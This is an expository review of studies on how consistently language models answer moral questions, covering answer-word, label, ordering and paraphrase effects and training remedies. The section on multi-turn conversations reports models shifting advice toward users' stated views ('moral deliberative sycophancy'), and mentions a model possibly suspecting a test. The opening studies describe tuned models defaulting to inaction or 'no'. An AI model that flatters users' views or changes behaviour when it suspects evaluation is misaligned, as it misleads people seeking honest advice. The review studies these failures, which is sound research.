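*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people on paired moral questions. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the first of four studies, the models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good.

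In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. A follow-up with 474 people found it again, along with a preference for the word "no". Most of the models changed their decision or advice when a question was reworded to swap what "yes" and "no" stood for. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, identified GPT-4o as the exception.

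A bias towards inaction is easy to confuse with a bias towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One question is "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and the other is whether you stay in the meeting instead of helping. A model with either bias answers "no" to the first question, so only the second distinguishes them. A model that always prefers inaction answers "yes" to the second, while one that always prefers "no" answers "no" again, which would mean neither leaving nor staying.

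Another study tested 491 people and four models on everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" forms averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the models. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

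Some double "no" answers may be consistent. 404 Media also describes the Reddit questions in the forum's own terms, as asking whether somebody is in the wrong for doing something and for not doing it. If both choices are acceptable, "no" is the right answer to both questions. That can't explain the roommate example, where the person has to do one or the other.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version had both biases, while the original pretrained model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Chatbot training is therefore a likely cause, though a comparison within one family of models can't show that it causes the biases in others.

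### The pull of "must"

*Deontological Keyword Bias* tested how far words such as "must" and "ought to" affect a model's classification of a sentence. It used 445 sentences from a set about duties and 445 from a set about common sense, and asked models whether each was "deontic", meaning that it expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the common-sense sentences as deontic without such a word and 98% with one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share rose from 1% to 86%.

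People reacted to the words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding one of these words raised the average human rating of common-sense sentences from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The main prompt, though, asked about the sentence rather than the act, so "yes" may be the correct answer for "You must carry an umbrella" even if nobody has a duty to carry one. When the researchers asked whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the common-sense sentences, with or without "must". They also wrote 110 scenarios in which somebody could not meet an obligation, and asked whether the person still had to comply. The added words made little difference to the answers in these scenarios.

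The results are better evidence that models classify sentences by keyword than that they invent duties. The researchers showed models two positive and two negative examples and asked them to reason. Averaged over six models, the share of common-sense sentences classed as obligations then fell from 88% to 28%, while the share for sentences about duties stayed at 95%.

A paired test should keep words of obligation out of the description of the case and should not treat them as interchangeable. On the common-sense sentences, "must" produced a positive classification 86% of the time and "have to" only 64%.

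### Letters, positions and nine wordings of a norm

Multiple-choice questions have their own distortions. In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues gave twelve models a choice between two actions labelled A and B, then rearranged the options in several ways. Swapping the texts changes both the letter and the position of each action. Swapping the letters changes only the letter, and swapping whole lines changes only the position. The table shows how often three of the models chose the same action again, in 680 scenarios where neither action was clearly right.

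| Model | Texts exchanged | Letters exchanged | Whole lines exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2b | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.3% |

Llama-2-13b mostly chose the option labelled B, so it looked very consistent when each action kept its letter and very inconsistent when the letters changed. Gemma-2b mostly chose by position. Only Mixtral-8x7B seems to have chosen mainly by content. A tester who changed only the order of the actions, or only their letters, could have ranked one of the other two models above Mixtral.

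These effects can undermine conclusions about what models value. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers, and concluded that some earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models were untenable. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, report that models gave more negative judgements when they had to choose between two answers than when they used a scale.

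Kiehne and colleagues tested wording on a much larger scale. Their Moral Bias Probe puts about 12,000 norms written by American crowdworkers into nine wordings each, giving 108,000 prompts. A model fills in the blank in sentences such as "It is __ to neglect children", "Neglecting children? That is __" and "If I were neglecting children that would be __". The researchers separately add up the probabilities it gives to positive and negative words, and take the larger total as its verdict.

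They then compare the nine wordings two at a time, which makes 36 pairs, and count how often the verdicts conflict. Across 15 pretrained models, the average was 20.6%. If one wording disagreed with the other eight on every norm, 8 of the 36 pairs would conflict, or 22%. A five-to-four split, the most divided result possible, gives 56%. An average near 20% could therefore mean that a single wording disagrees on almost every norm, or that the wordings split five to four on about a third of norms and agree on the rest.

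The figure fell to 16.8% after further training on a task based on the same norms, and rose to 27.2% after further training on one based on the reversed norms. In one of the worst cases, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave opposite verdicts on 76.7% of norms for a single pair of wordings.

Some of the nine wordings differ only in quotation marks, which cannot change what is right. Others differ in who does the act, such as "If I were" and "If they were", which should not matter for norms this general. Kiehne and colleagues warn that one outlying wording can make a model look very unstable, but they found no wording that was always the outlier. Human raters judged 95.3% of a sample of the prompts correct, so faulty prompts probably explain only a small part of the conflict. The models are old and small by current standards. The probe also sorts verdicts only into positive and negative, so it cannot distinguish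 a forbidden act from an unwise one.

### Separating the answer word from the verdict

Huang's study shows how to separate several of these influences in newer models. It covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. The models judged 20 dilemmas, each including an option that does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good. Huang asked separately whether the model approved of an option and whether it opposed that same option.

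Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the harmful course when "yes" favours it, and p₋ the share that favour it when "no" does. Then:

- z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 measures the model's stance
- b = p₊ − p₋ measures its pull towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative)

Suppose a model outputs "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of the harmful course, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Then z = 0.2, a slight lean towards the harmful course, and b = −0.6, a strong lean towards the word "no".

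Part of that pull may come from the order of the answers, so Huang put "yes" first in half of the questions and "no" first in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, close to the −1 of a model that always answers "no". Averaging over both orders separates this into −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from its position.

A model that favours "no" might still be reluctant to affirm anything, whatever word is used. Huang tested this by labelling the affirmative and negative answers A and B, and varying which letter meant which and which came first. Sonnet 4.5's preference almost vanished, shrinking to +0.04. This also makes it unlikely that the model was neutral, because a model that neither approved nor opposed should have kept choosing the negative answer under its new label.

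GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its yes/no answers looked balanced, with a pull of only −0.03 towards the word "no". When letters replaced those words, it favoured the affirmative answer by +0.42, and it still did so by at least +0.16 with every other set of labels and level of reasoning tested. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" had offset a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed. Luna would therefore have passed an ordinary test of reversed questions, which Sonnet 4.5 would have failed.

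How much bias a test finds also depends on how hard its questions are. Huang models the answers as

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, m is the strength of the bias and s is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Take m = s = 0.2. For an undecided model, with θ = 0, the two forms of the question favour the course 73% and 27% of the time. With θ = 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The bias is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the model's firm stance hides it.

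A low bias score can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still showed little bias, so it seems to be robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and its score was low because a bias towards "no" offset a bias towards whichever answer came first.

### When a bias excuses the model

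Most of Sonnet 4.5's contradictions reveal little about its moral view. Besides the yes/no questions, Huang asked the models to rate each course of action on a scale, in 24 versions that varied the range, direction and wording. Sonnet 4.5's ratings were close to the average of all the configurations, so it may have a clear moral view even though it answered "no" to opposite questions.

Huang argues that the ratings reflect the model's real view and the yes/no answers distort it, because several other methods agree with the ratings. In one of these methods, models stated a decision in their own words and a separate model classified it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions when both found a clear one. In the typical configuration, the classified decisions correlated with the ratings at 0.87.

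That is substantial support, though a correlation shows only that two methods order the dilemmas similarly. If one method made every course of action look slightly more acceptable, some close verdicts would flip without changing the correlation. The scenario descriptions also stayed the same, so a model could pass all these checks and still reverse its verdict when someone described the same scenario differently.

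Even if contradictory answers come from the wording of the questions and not the model's moral view, they still affect the people who rely on them. If a company has a model approve or reject posts by answering "yes" or "no", contradictory answers are contradictory decisions. Similarly, a magistrate who always ticks the left-hand box makes unsound rulings, even if their private opinions are sound.

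Luna's preference for affirmative answers is harder to excuse, since it persists when the labels change. A model that affirms both that it approves of an act and that it opposes it has endorsed two claims that cannot both be true. The model may have no settled judgement and agree with whatever the question proposes, so the contradiction doesn't show that it has two conflicting moral principles. Having no settled judgement would count against attributing a moral view to it on those dilemmas.

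Omission bias is different again, because whether someone acts or fails to act may matter morally. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a model consistently judges by that distinction, its judgements reflect a moral commitment, even if it applies the distinction more strictly than most people do. The model is inconsistent if it also answers that the distinction is irrelevant, or if it treats the same behaviour as an action under one description and an omission under another. For example, leaving somebody on a ventilator could be described as "continuing treatment" or "not switching off the machine".

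*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which biases to remove is itself an ethical decision, and suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. A preference for inaction might be useful caution in an adviser that knows little about the user's situation, but a preference for the word "no" has no obvious comparable use.

Many reversals happen when a model is close to undecided, and in those cases the problem may be that the question offers only two answers. If Ben's lie about the haircut is optional, a model asked to approve or oppose it has to make a choice that morality does not require. Even if the model reverses that choice, its judgement of the lie's moral status is consistent as long as it always classifies the lie as permissible but not obligatory.

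## How often language models contradict themselves on moral questions

Published rates of moral inconsistency in language models vary widely, partly because the models differ but mainly because researchers count different things as inconsistent, from a changed choice between two actions to a change in the wording of an explanation. Few of the rates measure strict contradiction, where two verdicts on the same act cannot both be true.

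### Surveys from 2023 and 2024

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 language models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was clearly better in 687 of the scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, while neither was clearly better in the other 680, such as whether to tell a white lie. The researchers asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates and both orders of the actions, without changing the scenario or the actions themselves.

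The researchers asked each form of the question several times, because mixed answers can arise in two ways. A model might choose each action half the time under every form, or it might always choose one action under three forms and the other under the remaining three. Both models choose each action equally often overall, but only the second model's answers depend on the wording. The researchers' consistency score is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. A model that always chooses one action under five forms and the other under the sixth scores 0.35, below their threshold of 0.6.

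Most models chose the better action in the clear scenarios. Some small OpenAI models gave firm answers to each form of a question, but their answers changed with the template or the order of the actions. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were consistent across forms and had fairly firm preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios.

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) compared written answers instead of choices. They took 10,000 moral questions, used a language model to write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models. A language model then inferred a "rule of thumb" (a short general judgement) that might lie behind each answer.

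Their score, semantic graph entropy, measures how consistent the five answers to a question are, with a higher score meaning more consistent answers. It treats the answers as points in a network. Software represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and calculates how similar any two answers are. Each answer gets a share of the network's total similarity, and entropy measures how evenly those shares are spread. If four answers are alike and the fifth is different, the fifth gets a smaller share and the entropy falls. Five answers that all differ equally from each other also have equal shares, so the score depends on the average similarity as well.

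GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score for its answers, 0.681, ahead of the more capable GPT-4 at 0.641. When the researchers scored the rules of thumb instead, Llama-2-13b came first with 0.575 and GPT-4 fell to 0.438, so the ranking depends on which text is scored. A model's score also falls if it permits the same lie twice but gives different reasons, so a score of 0.681 doesn't mean that 32% of answers were contradictory.

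One of their experiments varied a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Raising it made the model's answers to an identical question less alike, but hardly changed how much its answers to paraphrases differed. Those answers already differed at the lowest temperature, so the rewording itself must have caused much of the variation.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave GPT-4o and several large open models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared the answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open replies, and across four languages. On paraphrases and related questions, the models were at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants. The models were less consistent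 on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

The comparison with people probably overstates how consistent the models are relative to people. For multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, whereas a person picked one answer. If a model's probability of "yes" drops from 60% to 40%, its preferred answer has changed but its score barely moves, while a person who switches from "yes" to "no" counts as having reversed completely. This scoring difference may also help explain why base models (models before chatbot training) were more consistent across related questions than their chatbot versions, because a model that favours neither answer on any question gives similar probabilities on all of them.

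### A conflict rate of 78%

In August 2026, Nokhiz and colleagues reported a test that used four scenarios to measure consistency within one school of moral thought at a time. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes up terrified every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her he is at the grocery store. In another, a hospital director funds palliative care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. The other two concern dividing a library budget between busy and small branches, and dismissing an employee who has repeatedly broken the rules but is sorry.

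Each scenario has three prompts in the spirit of deontology, three in the spirit of utilitarianism and three in the spirit of virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. There are 36 prompts in total. Each describes the scenario, adds a sentence that stresses a duty, a consequence or a virtue, and ends with "Is this morally correct?" Three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered every prompt once.

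Human annotators and AI agents running on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The researchers then compared each model's three answers to the same scenario under the same school, two at a time. This gave three pairs per model, or nine in total across the three models, for each scenario and school. The table shows how many of the nine conflicted.

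| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing the library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Palliative care or screening | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total, out of 36 | 9 (25%) | 7 (19%) | 3 (8%) |

The paper gives average conflict rates of 25% for deontology, 22% for utilitarianism and 13.75% for virtue ethics. The last two don't match the rates it lists for each model and scenario, which average 19% and 8%. Across all three schools, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted.

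The headline figure of 78% comes from a single scenario, where the deontological prompts produced 7 conflicts in 9 pairs (top left of the table). On the other three scenarios, they produced only 2 conflicts in 27 pairs. The seven conflicts are also not independent, because one unusual answer can conflict with both of the answers it is compared with. Discarding four of the nine answers would remove all seven conflicts.

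Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three models, had the fewest conflicts, with 4 in 36 pairs. GPT-OSS-20B had 5 and Llama-3.1-8B had 10. The sample has too few pairs and scenarios to show much about how model size affects consistency in general.

### Whether those conflicts are contradictions

The three prompts in each group differ in substance, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe them as differing only in surface phrasing. One deontological prompt about the mother describes lying to her as a violation of the duty to be truthful and includes the question of whether "this" is morally correct. The next describes telling her the truth as rigid rule-following and includes the same question. Someone who answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second has condemned the lie both times.

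The researchers compared whole answers, so this alone did not necessarily create false conflicts. But the prompts can lead a model to discuss different acts and considerations. Some of the utilitarian prompts also include different factual claims. In one, funding small rural branches does more good than adding convenience in the city, while in another, splitting funds evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should take that difference into account.

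The prompts also didn't keep the models within one school of ethics. GPT-OSS-20B answered the deontological prompts about the mother by surveying Kantian, consequentialist and other views. All three of its answers defended the comforting lie in these circumstances, yet two of the three pairs of answers counted as conflicting. The supporting arguments may have been inconsistent even though the verdict was the same.

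The paper's worked example for deontology comes from Llama-3.1-8B. One answer about the mother said that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. Another said that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on considering the long-term effects. The researchers translated these as:

- M ↔ B
- M ↔ O(W and E)

M means that the choice is morally correct, and B means that the decision is based on motivations and consequences. O(W and E) is an obligation to weigh honesty against protecting her and to consider the long-term effects. The symbol ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. Together the formulas imply B ↔ O(W and E), which links a fact about the decision to an obligation. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that the two sides differ in meaning, and conclude that the answers do not completely align.

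But statements with different meanings can both be true. If M, B and O(W and E) are all true, both formulas are true too. All eleven formulas that the researchers derived from these two answers can be true together. The pair is still one of the seven that produce the 78% figure, because the paper counts every pair of Llama's answers in this group as conflicting.

The translation is also doubtful. Saying that a verdict depends on the consequences does not mean that the choice is right if and only if somebody took them into account.

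The example for virtue ethics is a contradiction only under an extra assumption. Llama-3.1-8B produced one answer that dismissing the employee might be the only correct option if the company allows no exceptions, and another that it was crucial to explore alternatives first. The researchers count these as contradictory because they assume that upholding the policy means not exploring alternatives. But a manager could explore the alternatives, find none that the policy allows, and then dismiss the employee. Oddly, the paper's table records no conflicts for this model and scenario under virtue ethics.

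Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation into logic can lose nuance when an answer hedges, and these answers hedge constantly. Their figures are reasonable evidence that small models shift their explanations to suit what a prompt emphasises, but poor evidence of how often those models contradict themselves. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the figures also don't show how often two answers to an identical prompt would have conflicted.

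### Frontier models in conversation

People who ask a model for moral advice often reply to its answer, and the model may then change its verdict. The benchmark *TrolleyBench* (2025) follows a moral dilemma with clarifying and contradictory questions and requires yes-or-no answers. One of its scores measures contradictions and another measures how much the answers vary. *TrolleyBench* describes the consistency of DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini as "middling". In any test of this kind, a changed answer may be correct if the follow-up adds a relevant fact.

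Tennant, Henke and colleagues separated relevant changes from irrelevant ones in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (June 2026). They simulated 48,000 conversations with four of the most capable models then available: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The conversations used 200 dilemmas from *MoReBench*, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. In one dilemma, somebody with a small budget needs supplies for a charity event and finds that the cheap ones come from sweatshops.

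The simulated user asked for advice, gave one reason for the action and one against it, then asked "So what do I do?" The researchers varied the order of the two reasons and whether the user gave them in one message or two. In some conversations the user also said what they thought they should do. In others the user chatted about something irrelevant, such as the weather, or added a relevant fact.

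Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated every piece of advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of answers, its ratings matched human ratings exactly 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

| What changed | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| The user added small talk | Average shift of less than 0.03 points |
| The user added a relevant fact | Average shift of up to 0.66 points on everyday dilemmas |
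| The user stated a view | Average shift of 0.04 to 0.13 points towards that view for the Gemini and GPT models, and no significant shift for Claude |
| The two reasons came in the opposite order | Advice reversed in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model |
| The two reasons came in separate messages | Advice reversed in 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the model |

The largest average shift towards the user's view was 0.13 points on a scale two points wide, and the paper reports this as 6.5%. The percentage measures the size of the average shift, not the share of verdicts that changed. Most verdicts moved little, but a few moved by as much as 1.5 points, enough to turn clear advice against an action into clear advice for it.

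The models' reasons sometimes shifted too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, encouraged someone torn between art and a conventional job to think of the job as a "patron" of the art. Such language justifies what the user already wants. An AI judge found more of it in conversations where the user had stated a view, especially right after the user stated it. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. The judge also flagged such language when the user had stated no view, so not all of it was a response to the user's opinion.

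Claude's resistance to the user's opinion is hard to assess because a model that never changed its advice would get a perfect score on every test of irrelevant changes. Claude responded to relevant facts in everyday dilemmas, but less than the other models did. In the dilemmas about AI agents, new facts that favoured the action moved its advice by only about 0.15 points on average, while facts that counted against the action had more effect. In one everyday case, the user claimed that armed guards were searching everyone who left a resort, and Claude suggested that the user was inventing obstacles to justify doing nothing. The researchers say Claude may have suspected a test.

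The order of the reasons made no significant difference on average when the user gave both in one message. When they came in separate messages, all four models favoured whichever came last. By then the model had already replied to the first reason, so its earlier advice was part of the conversation. But it had the same facts by the end, and nothing about the dilemma gives the later reason more weight.

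Chance could explain some of the individual reversals, but not an average effect that goes the same way in all four models. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, and although they set the models' temperature to zero, commercial models can still vary slightly at that setting. If identical conversations ended in opposite advice 8% of the time, the order of the reasons would account for much less of a 13% reversal rate than it appears to.

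The reversals are also not necessarily contradictions, because both options may have been permissible. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and their users asked "Should I do this?" rather than "Is this obligatory?" The person who gets the advice can still reasonably complain that it depended on the order in which they happened to mention two facts.

### Distractors and rankings

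A different kind of test supports the finding about small talk. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes an experiment in which models picked out the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases, first without distracting material and then with it. The distractions hardly changed their answers, although a model with only half a billion parameters did much worse. Kilov and colleagues had found that some older models handled irrelevant details less well. Lazar acknowledges that the newer test may be too easy to tell good models apart.

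Resisting distractions means judging the same case the same way. Lazar, a philosopher, thinks the harder problem is coherence, which means making judgements about different cases fit together. He, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested the coherence of models' preferences between statements. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, gradually increasing some good feature, such as the size of a gift to charity. The models' preferences matched the intended order about 97% of the time.

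Each version was then compared 20 times with each of 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers larger gifts to smaller ones should choose the larger gift over, say, a new park at least as often as it chooses the smaller gift. The best models scored 70% to 80% on this test, and a base model scored 10%. Some failures may be due to chance, since 20 comparisons give only a rough estimate of how often a model chooses a statement. The models were more coherent on statements that resembled the material in their alignment training, the stage at which developers shape a model's values and behaviour.

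The gap between 97% and 80% shows that a model can order a set of options correctly when they are presented together and still treat them inconsistently when they are presented one at a time. These figures measure preferences between statements, not verdicts on acts, but the same inconsistency could occur in moral verdicts.

### Mismatched reasons

A model can also give the same verdict every time but justify it with a principle that supports the opposite verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compares models' justifications with the actions they chose, and reports a systematic mismatch in some models. The mismatch appeared across model sizes and ways of prompting. Nearly all the justifications belonged to the highest stages on a scale of moral development, where people appeal to general principles, and model size made little practical difference. The sophistication of a justification is therefore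 a bad guide to whether the verdict follows from it.

A model can have good reason to apply different principles to different dilemmas. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway and colleagues found that more capable models appealed increasingly to duties when the two groups in a dilemma were the same size, and to consequences when one group was larger. A person who cares about both duties and numbers might do the same, because equal numbers give no reason to choose one group over the other.

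### Which inconsistencies have fallen with capability

Language models have improved most clearly at ignoring irrelevant material in a question. Such material confused very small models and lowered the performance of some models from 2024 and early 2025, but it had almost no effect on the frontier models that Tennant and colleagues tested. Capable models also seem to handle changes in a question's format better than the smallest models in the 2023 survey did. That improvement is less complete, since answer words such as "yes" and "no" still swayed some models from 2025 and 2026.

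The order of reasons in a conversation and the user's stated opinion still affect some frontier models. In a rough comparison of Google's two models, both influences were on average at least as strong in Gemini 3.1 Pro as in the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's results suggest that a capable model need not follow the user's opinion. Claude did lean towards whichever reason came last, but less than the other three models. Mismatches between justification and choice also seem to persist in larger models.

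The trend in plain contradictions is unknown. None of these studies asked a model, in separate conversations, whether an act was obligatory, whether it was forbidden and whether it was permissible. Huang's questions about approving and opposing the same option come closest but don't use these three terms. None of the studies tested the models released in late 2026, and the scores of GPT-4 or Llama-3.1-8B can't be used to estimate how often those models contradict themselves.

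## Whether training can make moral answers consistent

Developers can try to train an ethics model not to contradict itself, but its training labels may contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent, as the majority verdicts on Ann's haircut did. Suppose Ben told Ann he would "try to help" her move house on Saturday, and has since had a better invitation. Three annotators consider three claims, and the first two together imply the third.

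| | Ben made Ann a promise | If he made one, he must keep it | Ben must help Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Annotator 2 thinks Ben may break such a casual promise, and annotator 3 doesn't think "try" is a promise. Under the majority labels, Ben made a promise, must keep it if he made one, and need not help.

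Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends beyond majority voting. If a method gives every claim a label, treats all annotators equally, and decides each claim by the same rule using only the answers to that claim, its labels will be inconsistent for some set of consistent annotators.

Developers can avoid the problem by giving up one of those conditions. They could derive the third label from the other two, which yields "Ben must help" even though two of the three annotators reject it. They could instead discard claims on which annotators disagree too much. Each consistent annotator rejects at least one of the majority's three labels, so support for those labels adds up to at most 200%. If every label had more than two-thirds support, the total would exceed 200%, so these three claims could not produce a contradiction.

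Some datasets are stricter than that. ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, required four out of five annotators to agree on some labels, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026). If every label had 80% support, any contradiction would involve at least five linked claims. This guarantee depends on the same people labelling all the claims, which crowdworkers rarely do. Strict filtering also removes disputed cases, where people are most likely to want advice.

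### Adding linked copies of each example

Consistent labels are not enough if nothing in the training connects one answer to another. The simplest remedy is to add examples whose answers follow from existing ones:

1. Take a labelled example, such as "Is it forbidden for Ben to lie to Ann?" with the answer "yes".
2. Add reworded copies with the same answer.
3. Add "Is it permissible for Ben to lie to Ann?" with the answer "no", which follows by definition.
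4. Add "Is it obligatory for Ben to lie to Ann?" with the answer "no", which follows only if the developer accepts axiom D.

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, tried to train RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to answer factual questions consistently. They made copies of the training questions, replacing words with their opposites or adding "not", and changed the answers to match. For questions about causes, they also combined pairs of examples, so that "A increases B" and "B increases C" produced "A increases C". They then penalized the model for giving the correct answers to a question and its altered copy different probabilities. The table shows how often the model's answers were inconsistent.

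| Questions | Ordinary training | Linked copies | Linked copies and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (WIQA) | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Qualitative comparisons (QuaRel) | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Comparisons of two entities (HotpotQA) | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the linked copies. Without them, the penalty only reduced violations on the questions about causes to 11.4%. Copies that paraphrased the originals did not help on those questions, though they helped nearly as much as the linked copies on the qualitative comparisons. A model can learn from paraphrases which questions should get the same answer, but not which should get opposite answers.

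Training on copies probably helps most with the contrasts they contain. Delphi's training also included reversed statements, but few of them contrasted "never" with "may", the contrast on which its answers contradicted each other.

Much newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

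Inside four of the open models, the researchers found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as Paris. When the model strongly favours Madrid, the weakening may be too small to change the answer. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained models to shift further from an answer the more confident they had been in it. This reduced the failures and did less damage to other abilities than ordinary further training. Their questions were about facts, logic and images. Moral paired questions usually replace "forbidden" with "permissible" and ask for a yes or no, which may be easier for models.

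### Penalising broken constraints

Linked copies need a labelled example to start from, but a penalty can use unlabelled questions as well. Let O, F and P again be the shares of "yes" answers to "obligatory?", "forbidden?" and "permissible?". A simple penalty is:

penalty = max(0, O + F − 1)² + (P + F − 1)²

The first term is zero unless O + F exceeds 1, because the sum may be lower when an act is optional. In the earlier example, O = 0.7, F = 0.5 and P = 0.4, so the penalty is 0.2² + (−0.1)² = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

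Training changes the model in whatever direction reduces the penalty. If training could adjust the three rates directly by steepest descent, they would settle at about O = 0.53, F = 0.47 and P = 0.53. The penalty would then be zero, but the model would be answering almost at random, and its answers to "forbidden?" and "permissible?" would still contradict each other about half the time.

The penalty also doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. It is zero for the model that permits everything and for one that forbids everything. It would also be zero for a consistent model whose obligations and prohibitions were swapped, so that it required cruelty and forbade kindness.

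In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested penalties of this general kind on a task with no moral content. The task is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. If sentence A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so the researchers penalised the gap between the log probabilities of "contradiction" in the two orders. They also penalised violations of some rules about groups of three sentences.

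Before this training, BERT, a Google language model from 2018, broke the two-way rule in 59.6% of the pairs where it reported a contradiction in at least one order. Afterwards, it broke the rule in 25.5% of such pairs. Violations as a share of all pairs fell much further, from 18.1% to 1.1%, largely because the model reported far fewer contradictions. In one run, reported contradictions fell from about 18,700 to 4,700 in 100,000 pairs.

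That may have been an improvement, since the pairs were randomly chosen picture captions, and accuracy on labelled test sentences did not fall. But Li and colleagues found that without any labelled examples, the penalties can push every answer to "neutral". A moral model trained this way could similarly learn to call every act optional. Developers therefore need to train on some trusted verdicts as well as the penalties.

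### A penalty that coin-tossing cannot satisfy

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used a stricter penalty called semantic loss to train models they call LoCo-LMs. It works as follows:

1. List every combination of answers that the rules allow.
2. For each combination, multiply the probabilities the model gives to its answers.
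3. Add up the results and take the negative logarithm.

For "forbidden?" and "permissible?", the allowed combinations are "yes, no" and "no, yes". With F = 0.5 and P = 0.4, their probabilities are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which add up to 0.5. The penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. It is zero only if the model always answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a model that answers by coin toss no longer avoids the penalty, although one that calls every action permissible and none forbidden still does.

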